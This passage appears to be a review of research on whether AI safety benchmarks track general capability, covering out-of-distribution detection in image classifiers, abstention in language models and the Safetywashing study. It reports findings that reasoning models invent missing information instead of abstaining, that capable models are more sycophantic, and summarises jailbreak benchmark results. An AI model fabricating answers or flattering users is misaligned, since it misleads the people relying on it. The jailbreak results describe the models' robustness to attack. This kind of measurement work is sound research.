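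But adding more data is not enough. One ResNet-101 in the 2020 study was trained on 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains and ended up 0.2 points below the line. The content of the extra images matters more than their number, and researchers learned this by using test sets and measurements from robustness research.

The line supports the sceptics much less on corrupted images, where DeepAugment and AugMix beat the trend by 14 points, and not at all on deliberate attacks. It also doesn't guarantee that a hospital's most accurate tumour classifier will work on another hospital's slides. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows one too, so the hospital could look for the pattern by comparing several models' answers on the new slides before anyone labels them.

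## Whether detection of unfamiliar inputs follows classification accuracy

More accurate image classifiers are often better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but some of the most accurate versions of ResNet-50 are among the worst at it. Whether detection improves with accuracy depends largely on what made the classifier more accurate. This affects how much of the progress on detection benchmarks counts as a safety gain beyond what general capability brings.

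### The confidence-based detector

The simplest detector is the one Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, which treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each category $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector uses only the largest probability and flags a picture if it falls below a chosen threshold. With three categories, a picture with raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 has a top probability of 0.99, while one with scores of 2, 1 and 1 has a top probability of 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the first picture and flag the second.

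A weak classifier assigns low confidence to many familiar pictures, so its confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap. As the classifier learns its categories better, its confidence in familiar pictures should rise. If its confidence in unfamiliar pictures rises less, the overlap shrinks and detection improves. But a classifier that fits its training categories very closely could become confident about every input, including objects outside those categories.

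### Accuracy and detection across architectures

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classification accuracy and detection usually rise together. In open-set recognition, the unfamiliar inputs are new categories of object. The researchers trained networks on some of a dataset's categories, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested them on all of the categories. Across three methods and several small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95.

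Part of that figure may come from differences in difficulty between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and unseen digits are easy to detect. TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories, is harder in both respects. Pooling such datasets would produce a high correlation even if better accuracy did not improve detection.

A test on TinyImageNet alone avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues improved the training of one small network in steps and finally combined five networks. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 85.3%, and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 69.6% to 84.0%. The two measures had a correlation of 0.93 across the steps.

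They also tested networks of many designs on ImageNet. As unfamiliar inputs, they used images from 1,000 "easy" categories that are distant in meaning from the ImageNet categories and 1,000 "hard" ones that are close. The correlation between classification accuracy and detection of unfamiliar inputs was 0.88 on the hard categories and 0.63 on the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did not fit the trend, but its earlier training had included categories that the test treated as unseen.

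Another experiment used four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs, and gave a correlation of 0.97. Four networks are too few to establish much, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to almost 1.

### How much did specialised methods add?

Many papers on open-set recognition had reported large gains over the confidence-based detector. Vaze and colleagues noticed that the usual figures for this baseline came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. They retrained the same small network for 600 passes, with more varied distortions of the training pictures and a better learning-rate schedule. The table gives AUROC. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the network learns four CIFAR-10 categories, and the unfamiliar pictures come from 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 categories.

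| Benchmark | Baseline as usually reported | Baseline with better training | Better training and raw scores | Better of two leading specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 |

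Better training alone raised the baseline's average by 13.9 points, to 92.8%. ARPL+CS, one of the two specialised methods, averaged 93.0%. The better-trained baseline beat both methods on TinyImageNet and came within 1.5 points of the stronger of the two on every other benchmark except CIFAR-10.

Using the largest raw score instead of the largest probability added another 1.7 points and put the baseline ahead on four of the six benchmarks. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the same top probability as 6, 1 and 1. It therefore discards the overall size of the scores, which tends to be larger for familiar pictures.

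When the researchers then gave ARPL+CS the same improved training, its average AUROC differed from the raw-score baseline's by 0.03 points. On these benchmarks, then, specialised methods added little to what a well-trained classifier achieves, and most of the reported progress would not count as differential under Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule. Readers of the earlier papers could seldom have worked this out, because many of those papers did not report classification accuracy.

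### Does calibration explain the link?

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. The usual training objective is lowest when a network's predicted probabilities match the true ones, so unlimited data would in theory produce perfect calibration. The researchers reason that a classifier with fewer test errors should be closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a problem, such as an image from a new category.

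However, calibration describes confidence on familiar inputs and does not limit confidence on unfamiliar ones. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a plane. A straight line separates two familiar categories perfectly, and the unfamiliar points lie much further from the line than the familiar ones. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from the line, so it is more confident about the unfamiliar points. Using that confidence to detect them gives an AUROC of 0%, even though the classifier's accuracy on the familiar points is 100%.

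Better calibration would not improve detection. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large number would push every confidence close to 100%, which matches the classifier's perfect accuracy on familiar points. The order of the confidences would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0%.

This is an artificial case, but real networks also contradict the explanation. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The table shows five of them. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC is averaged over 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar pictures.

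| Training recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with large perturbations | 56.2 | 12.7 | 74.5 |
| The same procedure with no perturbation | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| timm C2 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 83.4 |
| timm D | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |

Two training recipes from the timm software library, C2 and D, produce the same accuracy and almost identical detection of unfamiliar inputs, although calibration error is five times larger with C2. TorchVision 2 has the highest accuracy in the table and by far the worst calibration, which is further evidence against the supposed link between the two. Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and detection AUROC was only −0.17, and adversarially trained networks accounted for nearly all of it.

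Vaze and colleagues give another explanation that fits the evidence better. They found that training increases the overall size of the numbers a classifier uses internally to represent a picture, and that the increase is much larger for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. The training objective also keeps these numbers small for pictures the network finds hard. Larger numbers give larger raw scores, so a network that has learned its categories well should separate familiar pictures from new ones. This also suggests that a training recipe that raises accuracy but shrinks these numbers might not improve detection.

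### One network, 56 training recipes

Three of the training recipes that Krumpl and colleagues tested gave higher accuracy than the original ResNet-50 recipe but made the network's internal representations smaller and less varied. MixUp trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another. TorchVision 2 combines both with further techniques, and it shrank the representations and reduced their variety the most.

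The effect on detection was large. When set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, the raw-score detector wrongly accepted 31% of unfamiliar plant and animal photographs with the original recipe. That share rose to 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2.

The full comparison used unfamiliar pictures ranging from close relatives of ImageNet categories to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 above that accuracy and 0.04 over the whole range.

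These coefficients are not directly comparable with the 2021 ones. A correlation of 0.04 across 56 networks would not be statistically significant, yet Krumpl and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001. They must have pooled thousands of results, one for each combination of network, detector and type of unfamiliar picture. Pooling adds scatter from differences between detectors and between test sets, which lowers the correlation. The averages in the table above show the rise and fall more clearly, from 74.5% to 88.9% and back to 74.3%.

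The improvement up to 76.19% is also hard to interpret, because most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained. Training against larger perturbations lowers both accuracy and detection, so the two would be correlated even if raising accuracy in some other way did not improve detection.

The fall at high accuracy was steep for ReAct and SCALE, which adjust a network's internal activity before computing a score, but negligible for GRAM, which compares statistical patterns across the network's layers. Many detectors worked best, or nearly so, with the original training recipe, probably because researchers had developed and tested them on networks trained that way. If so, part of the fall occurred because the detectors were too specialised, and new detectors designed for modern recipes might avoid it.

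Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, which were more accurate than the original ResNet-50 but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Four networks are too few to establish that this holds for newer designs, but they make it less likely that the result is peculiar to ResNet-50.

### What each study varied

The 2021 and 2026 results can both be correct. The ResNets in the 2021 study became more accurate mainly because they were larger. The 2026 study kept the network fixed and changed the training recipe, which can improve classification while removing the signals that detectors use.

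Improving a network's training recipe doesn't always harm detection. Vaze and colleagues raised AUROC on TinyImageNet by doing this with a single network. But they started from a poorly trained network, while Krumpl and colleagues found the decline only among networks more accurate than a standard one. The 2021 study noted that its trend looked less clear at very high accuracy.

Dataset size may matter too. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened with it on large ones. Vaze and Han both worked on the 2021 study. Krumpl and colleagues point out that the negative result comes from a narrow set of models, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of 56 recipes.

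This complicates the 2022 proposal to subtract the safety gain that capability brings by default. That default gain is positive for larger ResNets but close to zero or negative for modern training recipes on ResNet-50. Suppose a new recipe reaches 80% accuracy and 86% AUROC. It would beat timm C2 and timm D by about 2.5 points of AUROC at the same accuracy, which would look like differential progress. But an older recipe reaches 88.9% AUROC with 4 points less accuracy, so it would be the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar inputs.

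### Do detectors only find misclassified pictures?

A confidence-based detector can improve with accuracy even if it becomes no better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The familiar pictures in a test include some that the classifier gets right and some that it gets wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

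where the two terms on the right compare unfamiliar pictures with each group separately. Krumpl and colleagues measured both. For the top-probability detector, the averages were 90.7% for correctly classified pictures and 67.7% for misclassified ones, because the classifier tends to have low confidence in pictures it gets wrong.

If those two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise the total from 81.5% to 86.1%. The 4.6-point gain would come entirely from having fewer misclassified pictures to confuse with unfamiliar ones. GRAM's score was 89.7% for both groups, so the same rise in accuracy would not change its total.

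This effect probably explains part of the positive correlation in studies that rely on confidence, but it can't explain all of it. In the 2026 study, as accuracy increased, detection first rose and then fell for both correctly classified and misclassified pictures. Detectors that worked well on one group also tended to work well on the other. Most of them were therefore responding to something about unfamiliar pictures beyond the classifier's mistakes.

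Detecting a classifier's mistakes is also useful. The top-probability detector gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 84.8% of the time, while GRAM did no better than chance. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a doctor, a detector that flags misread scans may prevent more harm than one that flags only unfamiliar diseases. But detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are separate safety properties, and only the first depends on which answers the classifier gets wrong.

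### Better detection without better accuracy

Detectors applied to an already trained classifier support the 2022 claim that anomaly detection can improve without a gain in accuracy, which is differential progress in the sense Hendrycks and Mazeika intended. On a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, switching from the raw-score detector to ReAct cut the share of plant and animal photographs wrongly accepted as familiar from 31% to 17%.

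With TorchVision 2, however, the same switch raised the share from 78% to 89%. Krumpl and colleagues found that the match between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, against 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. A gain measured on one network may therefore disappear when a company adopts a newer training recipe. GRAM and detectors that use distances between the network's internal representations of pictures were more dependable across recipes.

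Detection results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs are used. Tajwar and colleagues compared three popular detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and none was best on every pair. A detector based on distances between internal representations beat ODIN, a refinement of the confidence-based detector, on 12 pairs. When they trained the networks on only a tenth of the data, the distance-based detector beat ODIN on only 3.

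Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs, gives a similar mixed result. Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it raised the confidence-based detector's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% while classification accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.2%, so better accuracy cannot explain the gain in detection.

But the method did not scale well. On ImageNet with easy unfamiliar categories, the raw-score detector's AUROC was 80.3% under ordinary training and 82.4% or 79.4% with Outlier Exposure, depending on the outside pictures used. On a dataset of bird species, again with easy unfamiliar categories, Outlier Exposure lowered AUROC from 88.3% to 79.2% or 75.2%. The researchers' analysis suggests that the method does so well on small benchmarks largely because its training examples resemble the unfamiliar test pictures. It is much harder to find outside pictures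 that represent everything a large classifier might be given.

Several methods improve detection without improving accuracy, so the 2022 claim holds. However, their benchmark gains may not carry over to other networks or other unfamiliar inputs.

### Questions that language models cannot answer

A language model has no fixed list of categories, so inputs from a new category are not a natural test for it. The closest counterpart is abstention, or declining to give a definite answer when the question does not allow one. Abstention differs from a model's ability to recognise that its own answer to an ordinary question may be wrong, and the two seem to depend on capability in different ways.

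In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models ordinary multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Falcon 7B answered 29.1% of the questions correctly, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 51.8%, barely above chance. GPT-4 Turbo answered 86.6% correctly and had an AUROC of 85.5%. Across the models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83.

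Calibration did not follow accuracy in the same way. Most of the models were overconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 and not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The model is miscalibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error. The weak correlation is further evidence that better calibration does not explain better detection.

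Those questions all had answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains why it matters.

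The researchers found that size had almost no effect on how often Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained when they should. The relation between accuracy and appropriate abstention varied between datasets. It was positive for school mathematics problems with missing information and negative for questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model could reach 100% by refusing to answer anything, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for needless abstention and found it was generally rare. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. Its 12% error rate could hide small differences between models but is less likely to explain large ones.

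Reasoning training made abstention worse. This training teaches a model to write out long working before it answers, and usually rewards it for a correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the training targets. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or worse.

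The models often invented the missing information. In other cases, they expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. This suggests that the obstacle to abstaining is partly what training rewards, as well as what the models can recognise.

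A simple calculation shows how rewards could have this effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess can never score worse than abstaining. Plaut and colleagues used a different scoring rule in one experiment, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile only when

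$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 2, only if more than 67% likely. The researchers used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model, which was enough to improve scores substantially under both penalties. The models did not change, so this is the language-model equivalent of adding a detector to a finished classifier.

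AbstentionBench covered models from 2025 and earlier, but later studies report much the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan tasks for robots abstain when they should. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when an instruction mentioned a missing object, but only 2.6% when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning effort reduced it. The study suggests that extra reasoning may lead a model to make a plausible plan instead of recognising that it should not act.

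*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, relative to how well they answered. It attributed the difference to reasoning training, but reported that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, so the damage is not inevitable.

Other targeted methods also help. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often, with little needless abstention, by adding standing instructions that describe when not to answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about changing facts and to abstain when there was no valid answer. It outperformed the much more capable GPT-4o on this task, so its advantage can't have come from general capability. But models trained this way did poorly on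 questions from other domains, much as Outlier Exposure lost its advantage when the unfamiliar pictures no longer resembled its training examples.

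## The 2024 study of how closely safety scores track capability

The studies of image classifiers each compared one or two kinds of robustness with accuracy. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues, compared many different safety benchmarks, most of them for language models, with general capability. It was the largest analysis of AI safety benchmarks up to that time. Some robustness scores correlated almost perfectly with general capability, and others did not rise with it at all.

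Hendrycks was the senior author, contributed the idea and made the main decisions about presenting the results. Mazeika was another co-author, so both were testing benchmarks they had helped build. Hendrycks had helped create ImageNet-A, the ETHICS test of moral judgement and the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, as well as two of the tests the study used to measure capability. The results did not all favour his work, since ImageNet-A and ETHICS tracked capability closely. But the conclusions support the rule he had proposed in 2022, so he had some interest in the outcome.

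The study exists in two versions. A long preprint was public by 2 August 2024, when co-author Adam Khoja published *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* to accompany it. The researchers presented *Safetywashing* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, that December. The conference paper uses a slightly different set of models and tests, and some of its results differ. The correlations below come from the preprint unless noted otherwise.

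### How the researchers measured capability

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. All had downloadable weights, because the researchers needed the probabilities that models assign to possible answers. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers also ran GPT-4o on most of the capability tests, where it was clearly ahead of all the others.

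Each model took a dozen capability tests, including MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). The researchers then combined the results into one capability score per model:

1. They put the results in a table $A$, with one row for each model and one column for each of the $m$ tests. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
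2. They computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of tests, which gives an $m \times m$ table $C$.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the set of weights $v$ that best captures what the tests have in common. Mathematically, $v$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$:

$$Cv = \lambda v, \qquad \text{capability scores} = Av, \qquad \text{share of variance explained} = \frac{\lambda}{m}$$

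Suppose there are only three tests, of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Knowledge and reasoning correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.5 with mathematics. The largest eigenvalue is then 2.21, and the weights are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. Mathematics has a smaller weight because it correlates less with the other two. A model that is one standard deviation above average in knowledge and reasoning, and average in mathematics, gets a score of 0.61 + 0.61 = 1.22. The component explains 2.21/3, or 74%, of the variation.

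With the real tests, the share was 71% for chat models and 72% for base models, according to the conference version. A single score therefore summarises most of the differences between these models. In a reply to comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of the researchers described the score as a weighted average and suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

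The scores are relative, so zero means average for the group. Among chat models, they ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Size alone is a poor guide to capability. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, close to the 1.21 of the older Llama-2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Training computation is a much better guide, and its correlation with the capability score was 96% in the conference version. The researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one).

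Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on a safety benchmark, set the score so that higher meant safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the combined capability score. They call this the capabilities correlation and give it as a percentage, so 80% means 0.8. For robustness in image models, they used ImageNet accuracy instead of the combined capability score.

The study compares these correlations with the 81.5% correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is about as distinct from a capability test as the two exams are from each other. The study counts correlations below 40% as low. The exam comparison is helpful, but the 40% cut-off is a convention, and a benchmark just above it hardly differs from one just below.

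### The robustness results

The robustness correlations below are for chat models and image classifiers.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool early language models such as BERT | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
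| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions altered to fool the newer models Alpaca and Vicuna | 45.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Harmful requests followed by text that a gradient-based search found | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside 1,405 templates collected from real users | −31.4% |
| PGD | Photographs with small, deliberate pixel changes | −41.8% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Harmful requests that another language model reworded repeatedly | −42.8% |

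ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. AdvGLUE's changes to the text include typos, replaced words, paraphrases and irrelevant extra sentences. The jailbreak safety score is the share of attacks that fail to make a model carry out one of HarmBench's 410 harmful requests.

The researchers included the original, unaltered questions as a control for AdvGLUE. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, compared with 65.5% for the altered ones, so the alterations did nothing to separate robustness from capability. A model that does well on AdvGLUE may simply be good at the underlying questions.

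The negative correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of −31.4% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −64% to 11%. The result for human jailbreaks is good evidence against a strong positive relation, but it doesn't establish that more capable chat models are easier to jailbreak.

Training can also change how safety scores correlate with capability. For human jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models, which have no training in refusal, and −31.4% among chat models. The pattern was similar for TAP and GCG. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was negative among base models (−19.6%) but positive among chat models (40.4%). The researchers separated the two groups for this reason.

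These results also show that general arguments about robustness can settle little. The preprint lists several that Hendrycks considered dubious. One is that intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness, since optical illusions fool even intelligent people. Another is that trivial pixel changes could not fool a superintelligent system. Neither argument distinguishes ANLI from jailbreak benchmarks, yet the correlations of these benchmarks with capability differ by more than 100 percentage points.

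### Fixed examples and adaptive attacks

Ren and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing static tests, which give every model the same examples, from dynamic tests, in which an attacker searches for inputs that cause failure. They suggest that static tests come to measure capability and that dynamic tests are less likely to. If so, the problem affects much of the field. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarks are traditionally fixed test sets, which researchers reuse to keep results comparable.

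Examples chosen because an old model fails on them are especially likely to behave this way. Suppose an old language model gets 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong, 120 because they are difficult and 80 because it relies on a faulty shortcut, such as assuming that two sentences agree whenever they share many words. A researcher collects the 200 failures into a robustness benchmark, on which the old model scores zero.

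A newer model without the habit answers all 80 of the easier questions correctly. If it also answers half of the difficult ones, it scores (80 + 60)/200 = 70%. A more capable model that answers three-quarters of them scores 85%. The difference between the two newer models' scores comes entirely from general capability. Both models may have bad habits of their own, but these would cause errors mainly on questions the old model answered correctly, which the benchmark leaves out.

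An adaptive attack avoids this limitation because it searches for each model's own weaknesses. PGD, for example, computes new pixel changes for every network it tests. If a better network has lost an old weakness but gained a new one, PGD can find the new one.

This explanation is convincing for ImageNet-A and ANLI. It would also explain why AdvGLUE++, whose alterations target newer models, correlates less with capability than AdvGLUE does. But Ren and colleagues found no clear drop between the two among base models, so the difference may be partly due to chance or the choice of questions.

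The jailbreak results are weaker evidence for the explanation than they seem, because none of the three sets of jailbreaks was tailored to each model. The human templates are a fixed list. The preprint's appendix labels the other two tests TAP-T and GCG-T, and HarmBench uses the T for attacks developed on some models and transferred to others. Even scores on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, had a correlation with capability of only −18.2% among chat models.

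A simpler explanation may be that the tests measure different things. ImageNet-A, ANLI and AdvGLUE score models on correct answers, which a more capable model gives more often. HarmBench scores them on refusal, and knowing more chemistry does not in itself make a model more likely to refuse a request for a poison. This difference would explain the low correlations even if every jailbreak were on a fixed list.

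PGD is a cleaner test because it rewards correct answers and adapts to each network. However, its correlation with capability depends heavily on which networks are compared.

### Why the PGD result depends on the networks

Ren and colleagues measured ImageNet-A accuracy on 63 standard image models, but measured accuracy under PGD attack on a different set of 64 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. Some of the 64 were trained against image changes too small to matter much, and others against changes as large as those in the test. Stronger adversarial training raises accuracy under attack but lowers ordinary accuracy, so mixing weakly and strongly trained models produces a negative correlation between the two.

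The conference version avoids most of this problem in a comparison limited to networks trained against changes of 4 or 8 brightness steps. Among these, Ren and colleagues found a strong positive relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD. An invented example shows how both results can be true.

| Network | Adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
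| Small | Weak | 76% | 5% |
| Large | Weak | 80% | 7% |
| Small | Strong | 60% | 25% |
| Large | Strong | 68% | 32% |

The large network is better than the small one on both measures with either kind of training. But the rank correlation across all four networks is −60%, because strong training moves the two measures in opposite directions.

The −41.8% figure therefore shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness when the strength of adversarial training varies. It doesn't show that better networks fail to become more robust once developers have chosen that strength. The conference version also reports that all the standard models did badly under attack, however accurate they were. As in the 2019 pretraining experiments, capability seems to help with small pixel changes only after developers have trained for them.

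### How many safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability. Besides the fixed robustness tests, these included TruthfulQA (81.2%), which asks about common misconceptions, and QuALITY (88.8%), a reading test that researchers use to study how to supervise advanced AI. Most tests of social bias had low correlations. The result for calibration depended on the metric.

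More capable models scored worse on some safety measures. The correlation between capability and safety score was −66.8% for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was between −81% and −88% for WMDP, which gives a higher score to models that know less about making weapons.

The figure of one-half is rough because it depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is a safety benchmark in the preprint, where its correlation with capability is 77.7%. In the conference version, it is part of the capability score. That version doesn't include the 40% cut-off or the claim that half of the benchmarks track capability.

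Several other results changed between the versions. The conference paper has 24 base models and 22 chat models, and reports 68% for AdvGLUE and 58% for AdvGLUE++. These changes don't affect the main pattern, but there is a more serious discrepancy in the results for MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games. Its correlations for chat models are between −46% and −53% in the preprint, and between 46% and 55% in the conference paper. In both versions a positive number means safer, so they reach opposite conclusions. Neither sign seems reliable, and the preprint notes that scores on this test barely differed between models.

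The conference version also shows that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on how capability is defined. Ren and colleagues split their capability tests into three groups and repeated the calculation for each. AdvGLUE had a correlation of 70.8% with knowledge but only 37.0% with mathematics, so by the preprint's standard it would be close to capability if measured against knowledge, but distinct if measured against mathematics. The correlations for the three jailbreak tests stayed between −19% and −42% across all three groups, which makes that result more dependable.

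The study left out OOD detection, transparency and trojans because, Ren and colleagues explained, these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. They did not test ImageNet-C either. The conference version does use ImageNet-O, the set of unfamiliar pictures, but combines it with ImageNet-A into a capability score for image models. This score rose with ordinary accuracy, but we can learn little about detection from it without a separate result for ImageNet-O. Hendrycks helped build both datasets to expose weaknesses, yet by 2024 they had become part of a measure of general capability.

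### How safetywashing arises

Safetywashing means presenting capability gains as safety progress, and Ren and colleagues stress that it can happen without any intention to mislead. They describe three ways in which it arises:

- **Association.** People tend to treat research as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when a different list of authors would make it look like ordinary capabilities work.
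- **Public relations.** Companies can look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability, especially when regulators or the public are putting pressure on them.
- **Funding.** Researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety when they apply to funders who care about it.

Ren and colleagues don't measure how common any of these is, but they give an example from industry involving a benchmark called BBQ. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell which of two people did something. A model that relies on a stereotype gets these wrong. Other questions supply the missing information, so answering them is largely reading comprehension, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The BBQ paper had made clear that these questions were meant as a comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported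 scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

According to Ren and colleagues, later robustness research moved away from scores that control for capability, such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption score, and towards scores that track capability more closely. This could happen without dishonesty, because a score that includes ordinary accuracy shows larger gains, and a researcher can improve it by using a better model.

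Ren and colleagues therefore doubt that rules about how to use a benchmark will last. OOD detection researchers commonly compare detectors on the same classifier, which keeps capability fixed. But if a detection score became well known and rose with accuracy, companies would have a strong reason to ignore that convention and report their newest model's score. They recommend that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck the correlations as training methods change. The conference version adds that a test can be worth running even if its score rises with capability, for example to track dangerous abilities.

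## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

*Safetywashing* advises safety researchers to put less effort into improving scores that rise with general capability, because more capable models will score higher anyway. This advice depends on greater capability causing the higher scores, and a correlation among existing models may not be evidence of that. The correlation also doesn't show how much a score will rise or whether the test measures the right property.

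### Newer models have also had more safety training

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* suggested that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work. If so, a correlation across models may exist because capability and safety work increased together, and it may be weak evidence about the benchmark itself. For example, more capable models currently do worse on WMDP, which gives better scores to models that know less about weapons. If developers started removing this knowledge from their newest models, the correlation could turn positive even if the questions stayed the same.

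The invented example below shows how misleading a pooled correlation can be.

| Model | Capability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, small | 40 | 30 |
| Developer A, medium | 50 | 25 |
| Developer A, large | 60 | 20 |
| Developer B, small | 70 | 80 |
| Developer B, medium | 80 | 75 |
| Developer B, large | 90 | 70 |

Among each developer's models, the more capable ones are always less safe, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models it is +0.54, because B's models are more capable than A's and B also does more safety training. If A builds a still larger model in the same way, we would predict a higher safety score from the pooled correlation but a lower one from A's earlier models. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The reversal was in the opposite direction for image classifiers, whose accuracy under PGD attack correlated positively with capability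 among similarly trained networks but negatively overall.

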